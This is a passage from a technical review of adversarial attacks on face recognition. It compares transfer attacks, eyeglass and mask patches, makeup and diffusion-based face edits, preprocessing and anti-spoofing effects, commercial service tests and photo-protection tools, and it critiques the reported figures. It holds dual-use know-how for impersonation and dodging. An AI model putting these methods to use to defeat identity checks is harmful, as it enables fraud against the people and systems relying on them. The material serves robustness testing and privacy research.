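The 64.00% includes momentum and input diversity, but the 7.0% appears to be for dropout added to plain FIM, for which Zhong and Deng's figure is 25.82%. Their surrogate and victim were also both ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training data, whereas MobileFace and IR152 have different architectures. MobileFace is also a small network, and dropout did relatively badly on small networks. When Zhong and Deng used MobileNet as the surrogate and Inception-ResNet as the victim, dropout raised FIM's success from 4.19% to only 11.74%.

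DFANet ran for 1,500 steps in the original paper and 200 in the later one, but results in the BPFA paper make it unlikely that the shorter run explains the rest. The BPFA paper shares two authors with the DPA paper and uses the same MobileFace and IR152 networks and LFW pairs, but runs every attack for 1,500 steps. The table compares the two papers' success rates for attacks transferred from MobileFace to IR152.

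| Attack | BPFA paper, 1,500 steps | DPA paper, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| FIM | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| DFANet | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Input diversity | 17.7 | 18.4 |
| Momentum, input diversity and DFANet | 23.5 | – |
| The same with BPFA | 27.1 | – |
| DPA | – | 67.7 |

DFANet did slightly worse with 1,500 steps than with 200, so the short run probably didn't hurt its results. The drop rate might have hurt them. Zhong and Deng used a quarter of the ResNet-50 rate for MobileNet, and neither later paper states the rate it used.

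Running more steps can also make an attack transfer worse. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) found that on image classifiers, the momentum attack transferred best at an intermediate step. A comparison that stops every attack at the same step may therefore measure one at its peak and another past it. It is safer to plot success against steps for each attack and choose the stopping point on the extra victim kept for tuning.

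The surrogate can change how attacks rank on classifiers too. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) tested attacks on 18 victims and found that input diversity transferred best when the surrogate was a vision transformer. With these surrogates, the translation-invariant attack, which blurs the gradient, sometimes did worse than the plain iterative attack.

### How much of DPA's lead comes from the method?

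The table above also includes a stronger baseline than any in the DPA paper. Momentum, input diversity, DFANet and BPFA together reached 27.1% on IR152, compared with 18.4% for input diversity alone. DPA's lead over this combination is about 41 points instead of 49. That is still a very large improvement, but DPA also used resources that the other attacks did not.

One of these is computing power. DPA needs 17 backward passes per step, or 3,400 per image over 200 steps, compared with 200 for FIM. Even a 1,500-step DFANet attack needs fewer than half as many as DPA. DPA also has to train two networks for 35 epochs each, although it can reuse them for every image.

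The surrogate's training data is another factor. For face recognisers, it can matter more than the attack, as Zhong and Deng's comparison of label and embedding attacks showed. Some of DPA's gain may come from using networks trained on BUPT-Balancedface. Testing plain FIM on one of these networks would be an easy way to check, but the ablation tables don't include this test.

The paper's evidence for random starting weights has a similar weakness. Checkpoints from both runs together transferred better than those from the pre-trained run alone, but using both runs also doubled the number of networks. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025), a study of image classifiers, handles this better. Its test of an attack that uses several checkpoints of each base network keeps the total at 28, whether the checkpoints come from six base networks or eight. DPA needs a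 similar test, comparing 17 checkpoints from one run with 17 drawn from both.

LGV is the only competitor that also trains further versions of the surrogate. It continues training from the published weights and picks one version at random for each step. In the DPA paper, it succeeded on 19.6% of pairs against IRSE50, while plain FIM reached 73.4%. Zhou's team attributes LGV's low rate to the random choice of a single version and the lack of diverse starting weights. But LGV should improve on FIM, and doing so much worse may mean it was badly tuned for faces, so beating it is weak evidence for DPA.

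However, Zhou and colleagues tuned DPA's own number of epochs and internal perturbation size for average success on a group of recognisers that included IR152, IRSE50 and FaceNet, the victims in their main results. This probably doesn't account for a 41-point lead, but it makes the exact figures somewhat optimistic.

### Which method to use

For a tester with one recogniser and no training data, FIM with momentum and input diversity is a sensible base. Dropout is worth adding if there is time for a long run and for tuning the drop rate to the architecture. BPFA adds only a few points to a strong combination for impersonation, but it takes almost no extra computation and seems to help more with dodging.

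If other public recognisers are available, attacking them together is the next thing to try, since they may already differ in training data, loss and architecture. DPA keeps the architecture fixed, so its diversity has to come from training. None of these papers compares DPA with an equally large ensemble of independently developed recognisers, so it isn't clear which would transfer better.

DPA makes most sense when the tester has plenty of computing power and wants to know how effective a transfer attack could be. The choice of training data is part of the threat model, because an operator who trains the extra networks on the deployed system's own data is assuming that the attacker has that data too.

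## Face recognition: patches, makeup and generated faces

DPA and the other attacks described so far change every pixel slightly, which requires control of the image file. Someone standing in front of a camera can't edit the file but can wear glasses or a mask. If a person will see the photograph, faint noise all over the face may reveal the attack, while a change of makeup would not. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) accordingly divides attacks into worn artefacts, imperceptible noise, and faces that a generative model has partly or wholly altered.

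### What replaces the pixel budget

A patch attack confines the change with a mask $M$, a grid that holds 1 where the attacker may alter the image and 0 elsewhere:

$$x^{adv} = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot p$$

Here $p$ is the pattern. A pixel inside the mask may take any value, so the mask's area limits the attack. In FACESEC, for example, accessory pixels may change by up to 255, while pixels under whole-image noise may change by at most 8.

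A small budget per pixel doesn't suit makeup or a new hair colour either, because both change thousands of pixels by large amounts. Papers on such attacks usually report image quality instead:

- **Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR)** expresses the root-mean-square change $r$ in decibels, as $20\log_{10}(255/r)$. Higher is better. Changing every pixel value by 8 gives 30.1 dB.
- **Structural similarity (SSIM)** compares brightness, contrast and local structure, and equals 1 for identical images.
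- **Fréchet inception distance (FID)** compares a whole set of altered images with a set of real ones. Lower is better, but a realistic picture of somebody else can still score well.

*AdvFaceGAN* (Huang et al., 2025) treats two images as visually similar when their SSIM is above 0.92, and the difference between them as hard to see when the PSNR is above 30 dB. Neither measure establishes whether the face still looks like the same person, which has to be checked with a recogniser or, better, human viewers.

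### Eyeglasses, stickers and masks

The best-known early patch is the printed eyeglass frame that Mahmood Sharif and three colleagues introduced in 2016. According to Huang et al., Sharif's team optimised the frame's colours by gradient descent, with loss terms that favoured smooth patterns and printable colours. The team assumed either full access to the victim model or many queries to it, so they did not show how well such frames transfer between models.

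In FACESEC, Tong and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer when they use eyeglass frames, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, or face masks. Cloth can't hold fine printed detail, so their mask has a grid of 16 by 8 colours. They measured how much momentum and an ensemble of four surrogates helped when the attacker knew the victim's training data. The table gives the percentage of dodging attacks that succeeded, averaged over the five recognisers that choose among 100 people.

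| Attack | One surrogate | One, with momentum | Four surrogates | Four, with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image noise | 31.8 | 42.6 | 72.0 | 78.8 |
| Face mask | 23.0 | 33.0 | 29.8 | 35.8 |
| Eyeglass frame | 6.8 | 8.4 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Sticker | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The largest gain on any one victim from combining momentum and an ensemble was 55 percentage points for noise, 16 for masks, 11 for frames and 4 for stickers, or four of the 100 test photographs. Momentum helped more than the ensemble for masks, but less for noise. The single surrogate in each comparison was the best of four for that victim. A real attacker couldn't know in advance which surrogate that would be, so the table somewhat understates the value of an ensemble.

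Masks may transfer better than stickers because their coarse grid gives the attacker few colours to set, so the pattern can't exploit pixel-level quirks of the surrogate. But a mask also hides the mouth and much of the nose, which could itself disrupt recognition, and these tests include no plain mask as a control. Impersonation tests avoid this problem, since covering a face rarely makes it match one chosen stranger. When the attacker knew neither the architecture nor the training data, noise achieved impersonation on 11% to 23% of photographs, while no accessory did so on more than 2%.

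Recognisers that compare embeddings were easier to dodge with accessories. When the attacker knew nothing about the victim model, eyeglass frames succeeded 79% of the time on VGGFace and 54% on FaceNet, while noise succeeded 26% and 55% of the time, respectively. The gap between frames and noise therefore depends heavily on the victim model, and would also change with a noise budget of 16 instead of 8.

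### Keeping the patch face-like

Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, found two signs that ordinary patch attacks overfit. Starting the optimisation from the target's face instead of the attacker's made a large difference to transfer, although both runs fooled the surrogate every time. As they raised the cap on how much the patch could change, transfer to unseen models rose until the cap reached about 40 and then fell.

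Their remedy is to let the attacker use only patterns that a face generator can produce. The generator, StyleGAN2, turns a list of numbers called a latent vector into a picture of a face. The attack, GenAP, works like this:

1. Start from a random latent vector $s$ and generate a face $h(s)$.
2. Cut the eyeglass-shaped region out of that face and paste it onto the attacker's photograph.
3. Measure the distance between the surrogate's embeddings of the result and of the target.
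4. Work backwards through the recogniser and the generator to get a gradient for $s$, update $s$, and repeat.

The generator's weights stay fixed. Recognisers learn from photographs of faces, so their outputs should be more similar for a differently shaped eyebrow than for a patch of coloured static. This fits the evidence that embeddings from different recognisers correspond well on ordinary photographs and less well on altered ones.

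The table shows impersonation success in per cent on 400 pairs from CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality celebrity portraits, with ArcFace as the surrogate.

| Pattern in the eyeglass frame | ArcFace | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own face, pasted in | 47.3 | 37.0 | 30.0 |
| Pixels optimised from the attacker's face | 100 | 36.8 | 27.3 |
| Pixels optimised from the target's face | 100 | 49.8 | 34.3 |
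| Generator trained on cars | 98.5 | 9.5 | 10.8 |
| Generator trained on faces | 100 | 58.3 | 46.3 |

The car generator is a good control because it restricts the attacker in the same way as the face generator. Its patterns still fool the surrogate but hardly transfer, so the restriction alone doesn't explain the gain in transfer, and the face-like content matters.

Pasting part of the target's face onto the attacker's, without any optimisation, transferred as well as the basic pixel attack. Some apparent adversarial transfer is therefore just disguise. GenAP beats pasting by 16 to 21 percentage points on the two unseen models, so it does more than copy, but the useful baseline for judging it is pasting's 37%, not zero.

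The advantage also depends on the surrogate. With FaceNet as the surrogate, GenAP reached 27.5% on ArcFace and 24.5% on CosFace, below the 30.0% and 33.0% of pixels optimised from the target's face. Adding random resizing to GenAP usually reduced transfer, perhaps because the generator already does the job of preventing overfitting. In a small physical test with one volunteer and three targets, the printed face-like frames gave higher average similarity than the pixel version in five of six comparisons. (That test did include random resizing.)

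All these digital results use the threshold at which each model is most accurate on LFW. As with RobFR, this threshold is probably more lenient than the one a security system would use.

### Makeup and facial attributes

Adv-Makeup (2021) generates adversarial eye makeup with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator to make images and a second network, the discriminator, to tell them from real ones, which pushes the generator to make realistic images. Adv-Attribute (2022) edits traits such as a smile or glasses by injecting patterns taken from the target's photograph.

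Adv-Makeup and Adv-Attribute did not transfer especially well in *Transferable Adversarial Face Attack with Text Controlled Attribute* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Across four victim models and two datasets, Adv-Makeup had an average success rate of 34.9% and Adv-Attribute 42.9%, compared with 49.5% for MI-FGSM, the ordinary momentum attack. MI-FGSM beat Adv-Makeup in seven of the eight cases and Adv-Attribute in six. The paper doesn't state MI-FGSM's budget, and a larger budget could account for its lead.

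*Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (Khedr, Xiong and He, 2023) describes SAA-StarGAN, which selects the most significant attribute for each photograph. It uses StarGAN, an image-editing network, to change each of 40 attributes in turn, and measures the cosine similarity between the recogniser's embeddings before and after each change. The most significant attribute is the one that lowers the similarity most.

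The attack then edits that attribute. It takes features from two layers of StarGAN's encoder, $f_{conv}$ and $f_{res}$, and mixes them:

$$f^{*} = \beta\, f_{conv} + (1-\beta)\, f_{res}$$

A decoder turns $f^{*}$ back into a face. The attack adjusts the weights β until the surrogate's embedding of that face is close to the target's.

The next table gives impersonation success in per cent, with ArcFace as the surrogate and thresholds set at a FAR of 0.1%. MI-FGSM uses a perturbation budget of 8. SemanticAdv is an older attack that edits one attribute without first ranking the attributes.

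| Victim | MI-FGSM | SemanticAdv | SAA-StarGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 29.3 | 30.4 | 37.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 25.8 | 17.5 | 27.6 |
| CosFace | 48.9 | 32.6 | 54.2 |
| SphereFace | 56.3 | 45.6 | 62.1 |
| MobileFace | 65.8 | 51.5 | 74.3 |
| ShuffleNet V2 | 56.7 | 47.3 | 65.6 |
| IR50-Softmax | 51.9 | 37.5 | 65.9 |
| IR50-CosFace | 69.7 | 45.0 | 80.5 |
| IR50-SphereFace | 52.7 | 30.7 | 58.5 |

SAA-StarGAN beats the other attacks on every victim model, and it beats MI-FGSM by an average of 7.6 points. The 35.5% in the abstract is its lead over SemanticAdv on IR50-CosFace, where it leads MI-FGSM by 10.8 points. MI-FGSM is a fairly weak baseline here because it uses one surrogate and none of the input transformations that helped Zhong and Deng's momentum attack so much.

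SemanticAdv does worse than MI-FGSM on eight of the nine victim models, so editing a natural attribute is not enough. Editing two significant attributes instead of one also reduces SAA-StarGAN's success on all nine. Picking the right attribute seems to matter more than making a bigger edit.

Khedr and colleagues argue that their images are also closer to the originals, but their quality scores look wrong. They report a mean squared error of 0.029 for MI-FGSM, at least seven times what a budget of 8 permits, whether pixels run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1. They also report an SSIM below 0.01 for stickers, which leave about 70% of the face untouched and so should score nearer 0.7. Perhaps the compared images also differ in cropping or alignment. Whatever the cause, these scores don't show which attack changed the face less.

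### Text prompts and diffusion models

Li and colleagues' own attack, TCA², lets the attacker describe the edit in words, such as "a female face with open mouth". TCA² converts the attacker's photograph into a StyleGAN2 latent vector. A small network combines that vector with an encoding of the text and a recogniser's output for the target, and StyleGAN2 generates the altered face from the result. The training loss is lower when the altered face matches the text and the target's identity, and higher when it differs perceptually from the original photograph.

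To improve transfer, TCA² trains on three recognisers as surrogates and keeps the fourth as the victim. In each round it holds out one surrogate and treats it as the victim, so that the attack can't rely on a fixed set of models. TCA² averaged 61.1% over the eight cases, 11.6 points above MI-FGSM but only 1.2 above Adv-Diffusion, a 2024 attack that uses a diffusion model.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can generate or edit a picture by adding noise and then removing it. Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *Adv-TGD*, adapt one of these models, Stable Diffusion 2.1, separately for every pair of faces:

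1. Align the attacker's face and mark a region to edit, made up of the area around the main facial landmarks and the pixels that most affect similarity to the target.
2. Compress the face into Stable Diffusion's internal representation and add a fixed amount of noise.
3. Remove the noise in a single pass, using a copy of the model with small trainable adapters.
4. Keep the result inside the marked region, restore the original outside it, and convert the mixture back into a picture.
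5. Compute the loss on three surrogate recognisers, update only the adapters, and repeat for 65 rounds.
6. Blend the finished face back into the full photograph.

Most of the loss concerns identity. One term raises the similarity to the target above each surrogate's threshold, and another steers the embedding along the line from attacker to target. A third penalises any remaining similarity to the attacker:

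$$S_k = \max\big(0,\; \cos(F_k(x^{adv}), F_k(x)) - m\big)$$

where $F_k$ is surrogate $k$ and $m$ is a small tolerance. A weak text term joins in towards the end. One image takes about 88 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

Adv-TGD averaged 85.9% across four victim models and two datasets, compared with 82.9% for DiffAIM, a diffusion-based makeup attack, and 69.6% for P3-Mask, the best noise attack in the comparison. It was weakest on FaceNet, where it scored 63.4% on both datasets and DiffAIM did better.

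The absolute success rates overstate how well every method works, because the threshold is set at a FAR of 1%, ten times looser than Zhong and Deng's, and the measure counts pairs that matched before the attack as successes. On MobileFace, 13.6% of the unaltered CelebA-HQ pairs matched, far more than the 1% the threshold should allow. Each dataset also has just five target faces, so one face that resembles many others could raise the results considerably. The TCA² tests also use this loose threshold and few targets, and their match rate before any attack is also high (12.7% on MobileFace).

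### Do natural-looking changes transfer better?

The four best attacks in the Adv-TGD comparison all generate or edit faces, which seems to favour natural changes, but P3-Mask beat four of the eight natural attacks, including Adv-Diffusion and TCA². The attacks also vary widely in how much they change the image. The next table covers those for which Ahmadieh and Karimian report image quality. TIP-IM, a tool for protecting photographs, is the only one of these that adds noise. The root-mean-square change, on a scale of 0 to 255, is approximated from the PSNR.

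| Attack | Average success (%) | PSNR (dB) | Root-mean-square change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 50.0 | 33.2 | 5.6 | 0.924 |
| Adv-Diffusion | 57.1 | 27.9 | 10.3 | 0.805 |
| DiffAM | 74.5 | 20.5 | 24.0 | 0.886 |
| Adv-CPG | 79.7 | 28.2 | 9.9 | 0.897 |
| DiffAIM | 82.9 | 24.4 | 15.4 | 0.739 |
| Adv-TGD | 85.9 | 28.2 | 9.9 | 0.981 |

The natural attacks changed pixel values by roughly two to four times as much as TIP-IM, so the table can't separate the benefit of naturalness from the benefit of a larger change. A noise attack with twice the budget would also transfer better. The larger change doesn't make the natural attacks more visible, because an even change of skin tone is harder to spot than speckle of the same size. Adv-TGD pastes its edited face back into the original photograph before scoring, so the untouched background probably raises its SSIM.

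Huang et al. come closer to a matched test, because they ran MI-FGSM at almost the same root-mean-square change as their own attack, AdvFaceGAN. AdvFaceGAN trains a generator that takes photographs of the attacker and the target and outputs a perturbation to add to the attacker's photograph. The loss limits the total size of the perturbation and sets a minimum for SSIM. It also rewards similarity to both people, because in their scenario the photograph must pass as the attacker as well as the target.

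Each cell on the right gives the percentage of altered faces that matched the target, then the percentage that matched both the target and the original person. The results cover 1,000 pairs, with thresholds set at a FAR of 0.1%.

| Attack | Root-mean-square change | SSIM | MobileFace | SphereFace | CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 6.0 | 0.895 | 97.6 / 96.6 | 86.0 / 84.5 | 80.2 / 78.9 |
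| Adv-Makeup | 7.5 | 0.974 | 20.1 / 20.1 | 37.1 / 37.1 | 28.0 / 28.0 |
| DiffAM | 37.0 | 0.824 | 65.6 / 57.2 | 52.4 / 42.2 | 38.2 / 24.3 |
| AdvFaceGAN | 6.1 | 0.940 | 99.2 / 96.0 | 83.5 / 81.8 | 94.4 / 93.9 |

In this comparison, ordinary noise transfers far better than makeup applied by a GAN or a diffusion model. AdvFaceGAN matches MI-FGSM on two victim models and clearly beats it on CosFace, with a better SSIM. However, AdvFaceGAN was trained on eight recognisers, while MI-FGSM used only ArcFace. In a separate ablation on MobileFace, AdvFaceGAN's success rate was 69.5% when Huang's team trained it on FaceNet alone and 91.4% when they added three more recognisers. Much of its transfer therefore comes from the ensemble, and a fair test would give MI-FGSM the same eight models.

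The two comparisons disagree on whether DiffAM outperforms noise attacks. On MobileFace, Ahmadieh and Karimian report a success rate of about 84% for DiffAM and 51% for TI-DIM, which is MI-FGSM with random resizing and a blurred gradient. Huang et al., using a stricter threshold, report 66% for DiffAM and 98% for plain MI-FGSM on the same model. TI-DIM should transfer at least as well as MI-FGSM, so the noise attack in the first comparison probably had a much smaller perturbation budget or a poorer surrogate. DiffAM may have been at a disadvantage in the second, where it fooled even its own surrogates only 37% to 58% of the time. Different photographs will also account for some of the gap. I would not generalize either ranking to noise and makeup attacks as a whole.

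An adversarial example is supposed to make a model wrong, but a recogniser that accepts a picture of the target's face isn't really wrong. Ahmadieh and Karimian write that the source face in Adv-TGD "gradually adopts the structural and semantic features of the target identity", including the jawline and the shape of the eyes, which is close to a face swap. Removing the term that suppresses the attacker's identity cut success on IR152 from 91.0% to 84.6%, so some of the attack's strength comes from making the face less like the attacker's. They report no test of whether human viewers see the attacker or the target.

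Huang et al. require the altered face to still match the original person. This is only a partial check that identity is preserved, because it relies on a recogniser in an experiment designed to fool recognisers. On CosFace, the requirement removes more than a third of DiffAM's successes and almost none of MI-FGSM's. In another of their tests, on FaceNet, rewarding similarity to the original person lowered the rate of ordinary impersonation from 79.2% to 75.5%, but raised the share of faces that matched both the original person and the target from 30.4% to 42.3%.

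A tester can do better by showing people the altered photograph next to other photographs of the attacker and the target, and counting an attack as successful only if viewers still match the altered one to the attacker. The tester should also compare each natural-looking edit with a simple baseline, such as ordinary makeup in the same style or the target's features pasted in. Realism matters much less if nobody looks at the images, as at an unattended gate, so the tester should then include conspicuous attacks as well.

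## Face recognition: testing the whole system and commercial services

In laboratory tests, the recognition network usually receives an aligned face crop that the attacker has already altered. A deployed system receives a whole photograph, then finds, crops and resizes the face itself. It may also check that a live person is in front of the camera. An adversarial example can fail at any of these steps, even if the attacker has an exact copy of the recognition network.

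### When the system makes its own crop

Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, measured this loss by using one ArcFace network as both surrogate and victim and changing only the preprocessing. They compared seven face detectors and four resizing methods. They altered 3,000 CelebA-HQ photographs of 300 people with three dodging attacks: MI-FGSM, LowKey and TIP-IM. LowKey and TIP-IM are tools for protecting photographs from face recognition.

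Every attack succeeded at least 99% of the time when it used the same detector as the system. The table shows the results for LowKey images made with the detector CenterFace when the system used a different detector. The similarity row gives the average cosine similarity between an unaltered photograph of a person and altered versions of nine other photographs of the same person, so lower is better for the attack.

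| System's detector | CenterFace | MediaPipe | Dlib | MTCNN | RetinaFace | YOLOv8 | OpenCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (%) | 100 | 84 | 80 | 58 | 53 | 51 | 22 |
| Similarity | −0.20 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

Changing the detector cut success by up to 78 percentage points, but the similarity scores differ little among the six other detectors. Success varies more than the scores because Croft and colleagues set a separate threshold for each detector, at a FAR of 5%. Dodging succeeded 80% of the time with Dlib and 22% with OpenCV, even though Dlib's crops gave a higher similarity, which should make dodging harder. The threshold must have been much higher with Dlib, presumably because the network confuses strangers more often on those crops. If so, it may also reject many unaltered photographs of the right person. The results don't include that rejection rate,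 so the success rates partly measure how well the network works with each detector.

Some face detectors can be swapped with little effect on an attack. LowKey images made with MTCNN still succeeded 98% of the time with YOLOv8 and 99% with RetinaFace, both of which crop faces much as MTCNN does. But for attacks made with CenterFace, crop overlap explained only about 15% of the variation in how much the attack weakened when the detector changed.

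The resizing method mattered little, except that MI-FGSM barely worked when it used nearest-neighbour resizing. The altered photographs kept a similarity of 0.99 to the originals when the system resized by any other method, and 0.87 even when it also used nearest-neighbour, possibly because only the pixels that nearest-neighbour resizing copies receive a gradient. LowKey blurs the image and TIP-IM shifts it during the attack, which would spread the change over more pixels.

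An attacker who doesn't know the system's preprocessing can optimise over several kinds at once. For MI-FGSM, the objective becomes

$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[1 - s\big(F(A_i(x+\delta)),\,F(A_i(x))\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to } \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

where each $A_i$ is one way of cropping and resizing the photograph, $F$ is the recogniser and $s$ is the cosine similarity. Croft and colleagues used nine versions per step, five with different detectors and four with different resizing. For attacks built on MTCNN and tested with OpenCV, this raised LowKey's success from 66% to 90%, MI-FGSM's from 69% to 89% and TIP-IM's from 84% to 90%. The abstract puts the improvement at up to 27%, but the largest gain in success in the results is 24 points. The pool of detectors used in the attack also included the ones used in the test, so this shows what an attacker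 gains by covering the common detectors, and a detector outside the pool might still cause trouble.

The absolute rates are uncertain for two reasons. First, the system in the main tests reused the crop position from the unaltered photograph, which no real system can do. When the team reran MTCNN on the altered photographs, the crop moved slightly, and LowKey's similarity score rose from −0.58 to −0.30. Second, the stated perturbation budgets are 8 and 12, but the reported PSNR of about 12.5 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 60, so either the PSNR is wrong or the attacks changed the images far more than stated.

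A tester can avoid the first problem by having the system detect the face again in each altered photograph, and should measure the error rate on unaltered photographs the same way.

### A second model to fool

Many face recognition systems include an anti-spoofing model, which is trained to distinguish a live face from a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. If this model rejects an image, the recogniser never processes it. An attacker therefore has to fool both models, and because they are trained for different tasks, a perturbation made for the recogniser won't necessarily fool the anti-spoofing model.

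*Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested impersonation on 1,000 face pairs from each of two anti-spoofing datasets, with a perturbation budget of 10. One ordinary attack, which used random resizing, fooled an unseen recogniser 83.3% of the time but fooled both the recogniser and the anti-spoofing model only 1.4% of the time. Across all the tests, attacks aimed only at the recogniser fooled both models at most 6% of the time when the anti-spoofing model was unseen. An attack optimised against both kinds of model fooled both 12% to 61% of the time.

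The joint rates probably overstate transfer. In one test, the attack passed both the recogniser and the anti-spoofing surrogate 67.5% of the time on average, but it fooled each of the three unseen recognisers at most 61.2% of the time. This is only possible if the average includes the surrogate recogniser. Excluding it would lower the best result on the unseen anti-spoofing model from 61% to roughly 52%.

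Zhou and colleagues used only one unseen anti-spoofing model. They started from pictures of spoofs, which such models learn to reject, so the low rates for ordinary attacks don't show that the perturbation caused the rejections. They also altered the pictures after the camera had taken them. Someone holding a printout up to a camera would also need the perturbation to work after being printed and photographed.

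An operator with both kinds of model should count the images that pass both on the same attempt. Multiplying the attack's success rates against each model gives the combined rate only if the two models fail independently.

### Four commercial services in 2020

The best-known test of commercial services uses TALFW, an altered version of LFW by Zhong and Deng. LFW's 6,000 pairs involve 7,701 photographs. Zhong and Deng altered 4,069 of them, choosing a small set that covered as many pairs as possible. The alterations were meant to make a recogniser reject pairs showing the same person and match pairs showing strangers. Zhong and Deng made the perturbations on aligned crops, then mapped them back into the full photographs. The services received the full photographs in one call per pair, and the attack used no feedback from them.

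| Service in 2020 | Accuracy on LFW (%) | Accuracy on TALFW (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.47 | 69.28 |
| Microsoft | 98.12 | 70.93 |
| Baidu | 97.72 | 72.07 |
| Face++ | 96.95 | 73.90 |
| All four combined | 99.65 | 72.33 |

Amazon's wrong answers rose from about 30 to about 1,840. Guessing would score 50%, but an attack that reversed every decision would reduce accuracy to zero, so the scores could have been much lower. The standard LFW procedure also fits the threshold to the test data. If Zhong and Deng fitted it to the altered pairs, the services scored higher than they would have with a threshold fixed in advance. Accuracy also combines dodging and impersonation, so the table isn't comparable with the Face++ impersonation rates at stated FARs.

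Combining the services gave the best accuracy on ordinary photographs (LFW) but no protection on altered ones (TALFW), where Face++ alone did slightly better. The services evidently made many of the same mistakes. Their accuracy ranking on TALFW was the exact reverse of their ranking on LFW. With only four services, that could be chance, but it is a good reason not to treat accuracy on ordinary photographs as a sign of robustness.

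In *Face-Off*, Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues (2020) examined how long such weaknesses last. Their tool for protecting photographs, also called Face-Off, makes a perturbation on a surrogate model and multiplies it by a constant to improve transfer. In August 2018, the team altered photographs of the actor Matt Damon, with Leonardo DiCaprio as the target, and tried them on Microsoft's Azure Face, Amazon's Rekognition and Face++. In August 2020, they resubmitted the same files, which still worked on all three services to varying degrees.

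Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that the services had not added defences against such images. The evidence for this broad claim is thin because it comes from many versions of one pair of faces. It does show that any retraining over two years had not incidentally removed the weakness. The services also differed a lot. In a test with 30 pairings of six celebrities and a perturbation multiplied by five, the right person remained among the top three candidates 16% of the time on Azure, 54% on Face++ and 55% on Rekognition.

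### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests find that commercial services are still vulnerable to transferred examples, but how vulnerable they are depends heavily on the attack and the threshold. Huang et al. (2025) tested ten impersonation methods on the face comparison services of Aliyun, Tencent and Face++. Each table cell gives two success rates in per cent, first at the threshold the service recommends for a FAR of 0.01%, then at the one it recommends for 0.1%.

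| Attack | Aliyun | Tencent | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 36.7 / 72.3 | 51.2 / 67.3 | 67.2 / 77.5 |
| TIP-IM | 20.1 / 58.7 | 46.3 / 66.0 | 57.2 / 73.8 |
| DiffAM | 0 / 3.7 | 11.5 / 30.5 | 14.1 / 31.5 |
| AdvFaceGAN | 79.3 / 93.5 | 76.5 / 88.2 | 89.8 / 95.3 |
| Sibling-Attack | 82.0 / 94.7 | 85.2 / 92.7 | 92.0 / 96.1 |

MI-FGSM succeeded less often on Aliyun than on Tencent at the strict threshold but more often at the looser one, so which service looks safer depends on the threshold. Sibling-Attack had the highest success rates, but AdvFaceGAN came close on every service with less than half the root-mean-square change. DiffAM's makeup did far worse than plain noise, as it did on the same team's offline recognisers.

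Two papers from 2026 test ways to protect photographs from face recognition. One of them, *Flux-Guard* (June 2026), tried protected photographs on Face++ and Aliyun and reported high average confidence scores for a match with a chosen other person. A success rate can't be calculated from this average, because it doesn't show how many photographs scored above the match threshold.

*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (November 2026) found that protection on Amazon Rekognition reached 74% at best, using 99 to 300 images per commercial service. No pair of different people scored above 10 on Rekognition's scale of 0 to 100, so any threshold above 10 gave no false matches. The paper therefore had to report a range of results instead of a single result at a FAR of 1%. Moving the threshold within that range could change the dodging rate on this service a great deal without changing the measured FAR.

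These tests used different images and measures from TALFW, so they don't show whether Amazon would still score 69% on TALFW. The results for Microsoft and Baidu are older, from 2020 to 2022, and don't cover the current versions of those services.

### Dodging as photo protection

Someone who posts photographs online may not want strangers to find their name by face search. Several tools use dodging to prevent this by altering the photographs, and they have to work in one of two situations. In the first, a stranger submits an altered photograph to a search engine whose gallery contains ordinary photographs of the person. In the second, a company has collected the altered photographs, and someone searches its gallery with an ordinary photograph, perhaps from a security camera.

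TIP-IM, introduced in *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks* (2020), addresses the first situation by moving the face's embedding away from its owner's and towards that of another person in the gallery. The paper tested it on Tencent's face search service with 20 faces that the service identified correctly before the change. Afterwards, a target identity ranked first for six faces and in the top five for 16. With so few faces, the true rate for first place could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The right person may also still be on the list when a target is in the top five.

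*Face Encryption via Frequency-Restricted Identity-Agnostic Attacks* (2023) reports that TIP-IM succeeded 70.4% of the time when transferred from ArcFace to a ResNet50, but that the right person usually stayed among the top five candidates, where a human checking the list could find them. It also criticizes TIP-IM for needing photographs of people in the gallery, since an ordinary user may not know who is in it.

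LowKey addresses the second situation. It pushes the embedding of the altered photograph away from that of the original, for both a sharp and a blurred copy, and includes face detection and alignment in the optimisation. It has no target face to imitate, and it penalises visible differences from the original. In tests reported in *LowKey* (2021), Amazon Rekognition listed the right person among its top 50 matches for only 2.4% of ordinary photographs of protected users. Microsoft's service recognised 0.1%, compared with more than 74% when the gallery photographs had been altered with Fawkes, an earlier tool with the same purpose.

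Both tools need a separate optimisation for every photograph. *OPOM* (2022) instead makes one perturbation per person, which that person can add to all their photographs. It lowered the average similarity between photographs of the same person on the Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Face++ services, but this test also reported only averages, without a success rate.

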